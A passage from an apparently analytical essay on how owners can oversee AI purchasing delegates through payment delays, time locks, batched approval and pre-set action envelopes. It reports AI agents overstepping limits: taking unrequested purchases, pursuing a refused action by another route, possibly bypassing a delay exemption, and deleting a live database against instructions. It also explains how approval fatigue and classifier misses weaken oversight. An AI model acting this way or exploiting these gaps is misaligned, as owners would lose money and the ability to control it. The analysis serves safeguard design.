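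The proposal also depends on a shared platform. Reid and colleagues say that no party on the open internet has the standing to set rules for all the agents there. No one has that standing over the 250 sellers of card either, so the print shop's owner would have to rely on a delay in his own outbox.

The same report recommends mandatory transaction delays for a different problem: many agents reacting to the same news at once. If one insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it together. When it raises its price, they all move to the next insurer. Reid and colleagues expect a delay to dampen these swings and give companies and regulators time to respond. But an equal delay for everyone would not spread the agents out. With a one-hour delay, agents that all decided to switch at noon would all switch at one o'clock, based on hour-old prices, which could make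 the swings larger. The delay would help mostly if companies or regulators used the hour to step in.

### Payments that banks already hold

Banks in several countries delay payments to protect customers from scams. Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks in Singapore have rejected or held for 24 hours payments that would bring the withdrawals from an account within 24 hours to more than half its balance. They do the same with every later payment from the account. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the rule covers balances of at least S$50,000 and payments made through banking apps and websites. The bank tells the customer immediately, and a held payment goes through after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. A customer in a hurry can verify the payment with the bank, for example by phone or at a branch.

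The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains that a threshold lower than S$50,000 could cause too many false alarms. Customers cannot approve payees in advance to avoid the hold. A bank may hold a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank, because it cannot see who owns the receiving account. Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt.

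The Singapore rule adds payments together, so it can catch a series of small ones as well as a single large transfer. But a thief could still take S$50,000 from an account of S$100,000 before the hold began. The rule covers only personal accounts, so it would not protect a business like the print shop.

Singapore's banks also impose a wait of at least 12 hours when a customer first pays a new payee, sets up banking on a new device or resets important login details, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), which surveys other countries' rules. A wait for new payees would suit the print shop better than one based on the account balance. The shop had never bought from any of the 250 sellers, so the wait would have applied to every overnight order if the delegate had paid by bank transfer. Orders from the usual paper merchant would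 have gone through without the wait.

UK regulations from 2024 let a bank hold an outgoing transfer for up to 72 hours. According to the Reserve Bank of India, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty led to the payment, and it must tell the customer the reason for the delay. It can use the time to contact the receiving bank or the police. The rule might help if an attacker had tricked a delegate into paying, but not if the delegate had made an honest mistake, as with the misread stock file.

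### India's one-hour delay, proposed and dropped

In an April 2026 paper, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, asked for comments on a proposed delay. The payer's bank would hold any transfer above ₹10,000 (about $100) for an hour, and the payer could cancel it for any reason. Payments to merchants would be exempt, because banks and payment firms have already vetted the merchants and customers can usually dispute these payments much as they would a card charge. The exemption makes sense for scams, since a delay helps most when the customer has no remedy afterwards, but it would cover most of what a purchasing delegate does.

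The bank based the threshold on fraud reports. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the delay could exempt small payments and still cover nearly all the losses. It would not apply to 5,000 separate orders of £50, each well below the threshold.

Unlike Singapore's banks, the Reserve Bank would have let customers exempt a payee or an urgent payment from the delay. It acknowledged that a fraudster could talk a victim into using the exemption. A delegate with access to the bank account might use the exemption without persuasion if it treated the delay as an obstacle to finishing its task.

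The central bank's draft rules of 23 November 2026 leave out the one-hour delay, as Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. The draft lets a customer name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person doesn't answer within an hour, the bank rejects the transfer. This default is the opposite of Singapore's, and it suits a voluntary check on occasional large transfers better than it would suit a shop with hundreds of orders a day. Merchant payments are exempt here too.

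Other parts of the draft may be more useful to a delegate's owner. He could block a payment channel during set hours, such as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A "stop switch" would immediately block any new payment from his account, whoever tried to start it. It would not stop recurring payments he had already set up, so a delegate funded by a standing instruction could keep spending. Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026) gives the proposed starting date as 1 July 2027, and the draft is open for comment until 14 December.

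It is hard to tell how much loss any of these holds prevents. When the Association of Banks in Singapore announced its hold, it reported that banks' security measures had averted S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. The hold had not yet started, so the figure cannot measure its effect. The association warned that legitimate payments, such as those for share purchases, could be delayed, but did not estimate how many. The Reserve Bank's case for its one-hour delay includes no estimate of losses prevented or legitimate payments delayed.

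Even good figures on scams would be only a rough guide to how well delays would work for AI delegates. A scam victim knows about the payment but needs time away from the scammer to realise that something is wrong, which is why Singapore's banks call their hold a "cognitive break". The owner of a delegate may not know that the payment exists, so a delay helps only if a notice reaches the owner before the delay ends.

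### Time locks on blockchains

Nobody can recall an ordinary blockchain payment, so any chance to cancel must come before it. A time lock is a program on the blockchain that carries out an instruction only after a set wait. Someone first registers the instruction, which everyone can then see. During the wait, an account with the right permission can cancel it. After the wait, someone must send another message to carry it out.

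Compound, a lending service run by votes of its token holders, uses a time lock to delay changes to its own software. The original version of the lock sets a minimum wait of two days. A change lapses if nobody carries it out within 14 days after its wait ends.

In September 2021, an update passed through this process with a bug that let some users claim far too many reward tokens. Despite the wait, no one found the bug in time. The fix had to go through the same voting and waiting, which took about seven days, and users claimed tokens worth tens of millions of dollars in the meantime.

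For an AI delegate, this suggests delaying instructions that add risk but not those that reduce it. An owner's order to stop should take effect at once, while a request to raise the spending limit can wait until the next day. India's draft similarly lets the stop switch work immediately but makes customers wait 24 hours to remove the trusted person.

| Scheme | What starts the wait | Length | If nobody responds |
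|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's hold | More than half of a large account leaves within a day | 24 hours, if the bank doesn't reject the payment | The payment goes through |
| UK rule | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to 72 hours | The bank decides |
| India, April proposal | A transfer above ₹10,000 | 1 hour | The payment goes through, unless the bank has asked the payer to reconfirm |
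| India, November draft | A transfer above the customer's chosen amount | 1 hour | The bank rejects the payment |
| Compound's original time lock | A change to the software | At least 2 days | The change lapses 14 days later |

### How long to wait

These waits range from an hour to several days. A simple calculation shows what the right length depends on. As before, d is the delay in hours, p the chance that an order is bad and V the loss in pounds if a bad order takes effect. Let c be the hourly cost of holding one order, for example from idle machines or a customer waiting for a print job. Let τ (tau) be the average number of hours the owner takes to notice a bad order.

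If he is equally likely to notice it in any hour, the chance that he still hasn't noticed after d hours is e^(−d/τ), where e is about 2.718. The average cost per order is the expected loss from bad orders he misses plus the cost of waiting:

total cost = pVe^(−d/τ) + cd.

One more hour of delay always costs c, but it saves less and less, because he has already caught most of the bad orders he is going to catch. The best delay is the point at which an extra hour saves exactly what it costs:

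best d = τ ln(pV ÷ cτ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pV is smaller than cτ, the formula gives a negative number, and the order should not wait at all.

Suppose that τ is 6 hours, p is 2% and c is £0.50 an hour, all illustrative values rather than measurements. A possible loss of £1,000 then justifies a delay of 6 × ln(20 ÷ 3), or about 11 hours, while a loss below £150 justifies no delay. The next table gives the average cost per order for several delays.

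| Loss if the order is bad | No delay | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £1.00 | £1.35 | £6.14 | £12.02 | £36.00 | None |
| £1,000 | £20.00 | £17.43 | £8.71 | £12.37 | £36.00 | 11 hours |
| £10,000 | £200.00 | £169.80 | £33.07 | £15.66 | £36.00 | 25 hours |

For the £1,000 order, a 12-hour delay cuts the average cost by more than half. A one-hour delay saves little, because an owner who takes six hours on average to notice a problem usually won't notice it within the first hour. A 72-hour delay costs more than it saves on the £1,000 order, but is still far better than no delay on the £10,000 one.

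The result depends heavily on p, the share of orders that are bad. If a filter picks out suspicious orders and 20% of them are bad, even a £50 order justifies a delay of about seven hours. This is a good reason to hold only payments that look unusual, as banks in Singapore and the UK do.

The justified delay also depends on how quickly the owner notices mistakes. In a batch of similar orders, he needs to spot only one bad order to suspect the rest, so τ may be much shorter. If τ is one hour, each £50 order justifies a delay of about 40 minutes. A slower owner gains less from each hour of delay, so if τ is 24 hours, a loss must exceed £600 to justify any delay.

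Large orders look especially suitable for delay because the cost of waiting is fixed at £0.50 an hour. They look less suitable if they are also more urgent. If the hourly cost rises in proportion to the possible loss, the best delay is the same for every order.

The least realistic assumption is that the owner is equally likely to notice a mistake at any hour. If the delegate places the £1,000 order at 10 p.m., a delay of 11 hours 23 minutes ends at 9:23 the next morning. The formula gives the owner an 85% chance of catching a bad order by then. If he doesn't start looking until he arrives at nine, the real chance is about 6%. Counting only the shop's opening hours towards the delay would avoid this problem.

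The owner could also choose the delay without using probabilities. If he checks every eight hours and needs up to an hour to read the orders and cancel the bad ones, a nine-hour delay gives him a chance to stop every order, because even one placed just after a check has an hour left at the next. This works only if he never misses a check, and the delay may be longer than is worthwhile for small orders.

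### Offers that expire and prices that move

The formula counts every hour of waiting equally, which suits paper better than concert tickets. Suppose a ticket still on sale has a 10% chance of selling out in each hour. After a 12-hour wait in the owner's outbox, the delegate has only a 28% chance of getting it. If the seller reserves the ticket during the wait, the owner doesn't risk losing it, but the seller may turn away other buyers for an order that the owner then cancels, and would reasonably want a fee for that. If a ticket will be gone in ten minutes, the owner must either authorise the purchase in advance or miss it.

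Price changes raise a similar problem. If the seller has to hold its price during the wait, the owner gets the same free option that ratification can give a principal, but on every order. The platform could prevent this by letting the seller cancel too, or by letting the owner cancel only orders that break the mandate. The second rule would stop him from rejecting a permitted purchase he dislikes, and someone would have to decide whether an order broke the mandate.

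The parties could instead leave the price open until the wait ends. The owner then bears the risk of a price change, and an order within the delegate's limit at 10 p.m. may be above it by morning. The system should therefore check the price against the mandate again before the order takes effect. A visible queue of pending orders can also push up the price. Anyone who sees that a large purchase on a blockchain will go through in two days can buy first and sell to the delegate at a profit.

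A business that makes its customers' agents wait may also lose sales to one that doesn't.

### Notices that reach the wrong reader

When an order takes effect unless the principal objects, an unread notice gives him no protection, so where the notice goes matters as much as the length of the delay. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, banks there notify the customer through the channel used for the payment. This works well when the customer made the payment himself, but if a delegate made it through the bank's website, the notice may appear on a page that only the delegate sees. According to the notice, a customer who knows the payment is legitimate need not do anything, so a delegate that believes it followed its instructions would have no reason to pass the notice on.

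The owner's notice should go to a phone or mailbox that the delegate cannot open, and the delegate should not be able to change the address. An Indian rule partly covers this for human customers. When someone changes the mobile number or email address linked to a means of payment, non-bank payment firms must block online transactions with it for at least 12 hours. NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* (2026) describes the wait as new, while Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026) reports that the central bank kept an existing one. The wait prevents a thief who redirects the victim's messages from spending straight away. It would help an owner in the same way if the firm also notified his old number of the change.

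## Batched approval and the limits of human attention

A timely notice doesn't help the print shop's owner if he taps "approve" without reading it. A delegate that has to ask before every order can't buy anything while he is asleep, but it may ask him for hundreds of small decisions a day. Batched approval collects proposed transactions and presents them to the principal together. It aims to improve his decisions by asking for fewer of them.

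### Five ways to ask

Suppose the delegate proposes 200 orders on a normal day. Its software could put them to the owner in several ways.

| Form of approval | What the owner sees | What his approval commits | If he doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each transaction | One order at a time, 200 times | That order | The delegate doesn't place it |
| Above a threshold | Only orders over, say, £500 | That order | Large orders wait or lapse, but smaller ones have already gone out |
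| Periodic batch | All 200 orders, or a summary, at a set time | Every order he hasn't struck out | The whole batch lapses or goes out, depending on the default |
| Exceptions only | Orders that break a rule or look unusual | That order | Exceptions wait or lapse, but the rest have already gone out |
| Random sample | Perhaps 20 orders picked by chance | The whole batch, if the software has held it | A held batch waits; otherwise all 200 have already gone out |

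Payments firms seem to be moving towards having people review only exceptions. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives describe systems that handle routine payments and pass others to employees because of their size, unfamiliar activity or conflicting information. The executives' companies sell such systems, so their accounts are better evidence of what they plan than of how well the systems work.

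Approval can commit the owner to more than the order in front of him. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes prompts that ask the user to widen what an agent may do. If the owner approves a £50 order for a box of card and ticks "don't ask again for this seller", he has also changed the delegate's mandate, probably while thinking about the purchase. His approval gives the delegate actual authority if it is still waiting to place the order, but may ratify an unauthorised order that has already gone out.

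Refusing an order may not stop a delegate from pursuing the same purchase another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If an owner refuses a card from one seller, the delegate might propose the same card from the next, so the owner needs a way to refuse the card from any seller.

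### Stripe's wallet for agents

Stripe chose to have users approve each transaction in its agent wallet. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains that the user connects an agent to Link, Stripe's service for storing cards and bank accounts. To buy something, the agent sends a request with an explanation of the purchase. The user must approve the request on Link's website or app before Link gives the agent a one-time card or a payment token, which can be restricted to one amount, currency and merchant.

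A user who ignores a request loses only the purchase. *Per-transaction human approval for agent spend*, a third-party page on sysdesign-wiki that dates the launch to 29 April 2026, notes that Stripe has not disclosed how long a request stays open. It also warns that the agent supplies the explanation for the request. A delegate that had misread the stock file would wrongly explain that the shop was short of card.

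Hill confirms that users had to review every request at launch. He adds that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could buy without asking. It is unclear how far Stripe has carried out this plan. Stripe later connected Link to Muse, Meta's personal agent, and consumers still have to approve every purchase Muse makes. But Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offers a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget.

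### What a 97% approval rate means

The best figures on how people answer frequent approval requests come from coding agents, which ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Those rates don't prove that anyone was careless. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a reviewer who reads nothing. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything. However, people may reject a plan because they want a better one rather than because it is dangerous.

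Anthropic measured the attention of 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the shop's owner. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The refusal rate's fall to 5% may partly reflect which testers got through 50 requests, since people who don't read the requests get through them faster. Even so, a rate that low is hard to explain unless most of those testers had stopped reading.

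People judge requests better when bad ones are common and the screen tells them more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Participants who saw a plain prompt approved 55.0% of these bad requests, while those who also saw the exact action, the original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt and 39 with the log. At those speeds, reviewing 200 orders would take 54 minutes with the plain prompt and more than two hours with the log.

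Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also tested purchases. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these out-of-scope actions. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third also approved $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

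Another group first set rules for types of action, such as spending money, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. On average they faced 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, including 61% for each of the two purchases. These rates exclude anyone whose rule had already settled the matter, but that doesn't explain the result for purchases, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending. Even if the other four would have refused, 54% of the group would have approved each purchase. Yan put all later recruits in this group instead of assigning them at random, so the size of the difference between groups is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when software asks them less often.

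Over longer periods, it is harder to tell habit from earned trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approval was deserved.

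Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear (some reports involved both). Users who turn off requests can still oversee the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent work longer but interrupt it more often. This kind of supervision works for purchases only if the owner interrupts before they become final.

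AESP's budget limits send some payments to the owner for approval, but Wang admits that the review queue neither detects this kind of fatigue nor limits the rate of requests. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes. If the owner approves them all unread, only automatic blocks are left to stop the payments. These may stop very few, because AESP sends payments that fail its checks to the owner instead of refusing them. Wang leaves batching to future work.

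### When the machine has already decided

Even a rested reviewer may trust the delegate too much because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Every approval request creates a risk of this bias because the delegate has already judged the order to be the right one.

Measured rates of following incorrect AI advice vary. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

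*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. After seeing the advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not change how often the advice misled them, but when they were misled, it made their estimates less accurate. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice.

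*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. That is mildly good news for the print shop's owner, who knows his trade and pays for his own mistakes. But the pathologists had made an estimate before they saw the advice, while he may not have estimated how much card he needs before the delegate proposes a figure.

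The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work. If approving an order takes one tap and refusing it means filling in a form, the owner will probably refuse too few orders.

### Reading a random sample

The owner could read fewer orders and give each one more thought. If a share p of the orders is bad and he reads n of them at random, the chance that at least one bad order is among them is

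1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of orders are bad, reading 50 gives the principal a 39% chance of finding at least one bad order, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. At 30 seconds each, 300 orders take two and a half hours to read. About 300 is enough whether the batch holds 5,000 orders or 50,000. Rarer faults require more reading, because a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ p orders, where p is the fraction that are bad. If one in 1,000 is bad, the principal must read about 3,000.

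A principal who reads only a small sample of the orders will miss most of the bad ones. If 50 of 5,000 orders are bad, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the other 47 will be among the 4,700 he hasn't read. If the software has held the batch, he can refuse all of it, or look for something the three have in common, such as a seller or a stock code. If the orders are final, he can only stop the delegate from placing more.

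The formula also holds only if he recognises every bad order he reads. If he recognises only a share q, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − pq)^n. The next table applies the refusal rates from the experiments to a batch in which 1% of orders are bad.

| Reader | Bad orders recognised | Chance of catching one in 50 | Chance of catching one in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reader | 100% | 39% | 95% |
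| Hossain and colleagues' participants with a full log | 67.5% | 29% | 87% |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants with a plain prompt | 45.0% | 20% | 74% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 7% | 34% |

The experiments used different tasks, so the rows are only illustrations. But someone who reads 50 orders properly is more likely to catch a fault than someone who clicks through 300 the way the testers did.

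A simple random sample is as likely to include a £5 order as a £5,000 one. If one order in a batch of 5,000 is ruinous, a sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including it. The owner should therefore read every large order and sample the small ones. The delegate shouldn't pick the sample or know in advance which orders will be in it.

### What a batch can show and hide

A batch can reveal a problem that no single request would. Each of the overnight orders was for £50 of card from an ordinary-looking seller. The owner would have seen what was wrong before opening any of them if a summary had read "5,000 orders for card, 250 new sellers, £250,000".

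Hossain and colleagues describe a similar problem that arises over a series of actions. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

A useful batch therefore starts with the number of orders, how much they commit the shop to pay now and later, and how both compare with a normal day. Departures from the mandate come next, beside the owner's original wording so that he doesn't have to rely on memory. The list of orders should begin with those he cannot reverse, so that if he runs out of time or patience, he can still cancel the ones he hasn't read. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a further confirmation for actions that are hard to recover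 from. The software could ask about each non-refundable order separately and let the owner release the rest together.

Grouping can also hide a bad order. If a batch contains 199 orders of £50 and one of £1,050, the average is £55, which looks normal, so the summary should show the largest order too. If the delegate buys £3,000 of card and cancels £2,900 of paper, a net total shows spending of only £100. A heading such as "stationery" can hide gift cards among card and paper. If the owner can only approve or refuse the whole batch, he may accept one bad order to avoid losing 199 good ones, so he should be able to strike out a single line.

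None of these experiments tested a batch of purchases, so the argument for batching is mostly that a total can reveal what individual purchases don't. The closest evidence is that Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than single commands. Like a batch, a plan shows the user several steps at once.

### Relying on a second machine

Software has to write the summary for a batch of several thousand orders. Hossain and colleagues tested a summary that states the combined effect of a request and links it to the evidence. Participants who saw it approved 24.2% of bad requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw the same facts in a log, and decided about five seconds faster. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The summary made no difference where the harm depended on a link across several steps, as both groups approved 7 of 30 bad requests.

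Those participants always saw a correct summary, but in real use the software has to find the problem first. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the summaries flagged 107 of 120 bad actions. Of 80 bad actions whose harm depended on earlier steps, it flagged 69, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. An owner whose delegate pays through several accounts may well have an incomplete record. Hossain and colleagues warn that the summary becomes "a new point of trust" and call for tests of whether reviewers notice when it is wrong.

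Anthropic has gone further and lets a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, answer most requests in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, it missed about nine of only 52 actions (17%) in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

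In the experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. An owner who knows that software has already checked the orders may read them even less carefully.

The summary software can also misread the stock file in the same way the delegate did, and so report that the shop needed the card. As with spending limits, ordinary code should calculate the totals from records the delegate cannot edit, and a language model should write only the descriptions. Each line of the summary should link to the orders it covers, and the summary should show where records are missing. The owner can then check the summary against randomly chosen orders, but if one line in 100 is wrong, he has to check about 300 lines to be fairly sure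 of finding an error.

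## Who bears the cost of delay, and what can replace it

A delegate that waits for its owner's approval can lose the purchase to one that doesn't. An owner may therefore refuse to slow his delegate down, even if he would be better off in a market where every delegate waited.

### Two delegates and one machine

Suppose two print shops each send a delegate to buy the same second-hand folding machine. The machine is worth £1,000 to either shop, after subtracting its price. Each delegate can buy at once or wait while its owner reviews the purchase. An unreviewed purchase carries an expected harm of £200, such as a one-in-ten chance of a £2,000 mistake. If both delegates make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting the machine.

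If both shops wait, each expects half of 10, which is 5. If both rush, each expects half of (10 − 2), which is 4. If only one rushes, it is certain to get the machine and expects 8, while the other gets nothing. The table gives shop A's result first.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Shop A does better by rushing, whether B waits (8 rather than 5) or rushes (4 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and expect 4, although each would expect 5 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

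The example assumes that review costs nothing and removes all the harm, that the seller takes the first order, and that the shops deal with each other only once and cannot make a binding promise to wait. It also assumes that the harm is less than half the value of the machine. If the harm were 6, each shop would do best by copying its rival, so both might wait if each trusted the other to. More competition strengthens the incentive to rush. With ten shops, each expects only 1 if they all wait, so rushing pays until the harm reaches 9.

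Most of what a print shop buys is not scarce, so an owner who waits a day for paper usually loses only that day. The game fits concert tickets, appointments and clearance stock much better.

Sellers can face the same pressure. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), businesses that sent the first proposal to a customer's AI agent had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. GPT-4.1, one of the least biased models in one test, still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If the print shop's owner reviewed every quote before his delegate sent it, most such customers would already have chosen another printer. These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, treats this bias as something a model must overcome before anyone can measure its real preferences.

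A common rule can change the result of the game. If a marketplace makes both delegates wait, each shop expects 5. The marketplace could instead fine any delegate that rushes. Rushing gains a shop 3 more than waiting if its rival waits and 4 more if its rival rushes, so a fine above 4 makes waiting the better choice in both cases. If the marketplace catches only half the rushers, the fine must be above 8. The clearance periods proposed in Australia would work as a common rule, but only on a platform that can enforce them.

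The seller can also end the race to buy by reserving the machine for the first delegate that asks, long enough for its owner to review the purchase. That delegate gets 10 if its owner reviews and 8 if he doesn't, so he has no reason to skip the review. The delegates still race to make the reservation, but winning that race doesn't commit the owner to buy. However, if reserving is free, a delegate might reserve every folding machine on the market while its owner decides.

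### What a right to cancel costs the seller

A seller who accepts a cancellable order may turn away another buyer and then lose the sale. Suppose a seller makes a profit of m on each box of card, and a cancelled order costs it k in handling as well as the lost profit. If a share c of customers cancel, the seller must add

s = c(m + k) ÷ (1 − c)

to the price of the orders that stand to earn as much as it would from firm ones.

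If a seller makes £10 profit on a £50 box, spends £2 on handling and has 5% of orders cancelled, the surcharge is 63p. If the seller can always sell the box to someone else, it loses only the handling cost, and the surcharge falls to 11p. But if every delegate orders from five sellers and cancels four of the orders, a seller that loses both the profit and the handling cost has to add £48, which nearly doubles the price.

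The seller could instead charge every customer c(m + k) for the right to cancel, whether or not the customer uses it. The fee would be 60p if 5% cancel and £9.60 if 80% do. A delegate that orders from five sellers pays the fee five times, whereas a surcharge on completed orders falls partly on customers who never cancel. The fee is therefore better than the surcharge at discouraging delegates from ordering more than they want.

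The right is worth buying only if the owner uses it in time. If 2% of his £50 orders are worthless and he catches them all, the right saves him an average of £1 an order, more than the 60p fee. If he catches only half, it saves him 50p, so he should order without it. In the folding machine example, a reservation is worth up to 2 to the shop that gets it, so the seller and the shop can agree on a price if the reservation costs the seller less than 2.

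When a law gives every customer a free right to cancel, as the European right of withdrawal does, the seller bears the cost first and can pass it on through higher prices. Goodwin notes that in disputes over US card payments, large merchants can use their contracts to shift the risk to the platform that runs the agent, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

### Deciding before the delegate acts

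The folding machine example also assumes that the owner has to review the purchase after the delegate has found it. If he could decide beforehand, the delegate could buy at full speed without the harm. Automatic limits on share trades already work this way. But the owner would have to judge a purchase he hasn't seen.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes an "action envelope" for AI systems that write, defend and test software. An accountable person decides in advance which actions the system may take at speed and within what bounds. The organisation must be able to reverse every action inside the envelope within a time it can tolerate. Blocking a suspicious internet address, for example, qualifies because the block expires automatically. The system takes actions inside the envelope without asking, and people check them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval or,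 if it can't wait, isn't available to the system.

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important test because it "converts an error into a cost". He points to a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite being explicitly told not to change anything. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. Only people may widen the envelope, and the organisation records who widened it.

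The idea carries over fairly easily to purchases, though the article doesn't cover them. The print shop's owner could let his delegate place any order that he can cancel free of charge for 24 hours. The overnight orders for card would have gone through only if the 250 sellers offered those terms. He would still need a spending limit, since cancelling 5,000 orders is hard even when each one is easy to cancel. The delegate couldn't buy a last-minute concert ticket, however good the price. Sellers would also have to be willing to bear the cost of cancelled orders.

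Ghanem's table of conditions is looser than the proposal's main argument. It would let a system act within an envelope if its action is either easy to reverse or easy to verify independently. On that reading, the delegate could place a final order for ink if ordinary software could confirm that the shop needed that exact cartridge. This seems sensible for routine stock, but it gives up protection against mistakes the software wasn't built to detect. The article reports no experiment on how well envelopes work.

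*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting more of the principal's judgement into rules. Its "legal interlock" is software that checks each act of an AI agent against contracts and policies written partly in code. Before each act, the interlock allows it, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person or forwards it to a central system that holds the agent's current legal status. The agent cannot bypass an escalation. In the paper's example of a payment between two banks, the paying bank's interlock checks the payment against the client's instruction, the agent's limit and the contract between the banks. The other bank's interlock applies the same shared clauses.

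An ordinary spending limit binds only the shop's side, but a supplier with an interlock could refuse an order that broke the owner's rules. The interlock would also refuse further orders after receiving word that the owner had withdrawn the delegate's authority. Apparent authority can outlast the withdrawal, but the parties could agree in advance that recording the withdrawal counts as notice. If word of it didn't reach the supplier, the delegate's electronic credential would still expire. With a ten-minute credential, a delegate placing ten £50 orders a minute could commit another £5,000 before it expired. These protections don't cover orders from sellers who haven't joined the system.

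The evidence for the interlock is indirect. Blycha and colleagues cite a study in which a simpler layer of rules outside the model improved four AI models' answers to questions about public services in two Australian states. The study's recommendations cover single answers, not agents that act. Blycha and colleagues leave tests of their own system to future simulations.

### A flight that meets every instruction

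Goodwin's example of the connecting flight tests both proposals on something the principal didn't foresee. Suppose the principal asks for a flight on a certain day for at most £500, without mentioning connections, and the delegate finds one with an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

Under an action envelope, the delegate may book a refundable ticket at once, and the owner can cancel it if he notices the problem with the connection before the refund deadline. If the ticket is non-refundable, the delegate has to ask the owner first. The owner might still approve it without reading the itinerary, and the fare might rise while he decides. But nobody has to predict the problem with the connection, because the rule depends on whether the owner can undo the booking.

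The protection can be expensive. If an ordinary ticket costs £400 and a fully refundable one £480, the extra £80 is worthwhile only if more than one booking in six would otherwise be a total loss. At an error rate of 2%, the right to a refund is worth at most about £8. An owner who books many flights would do better to approve the non-refundable ones himself or accept an occasional loss.

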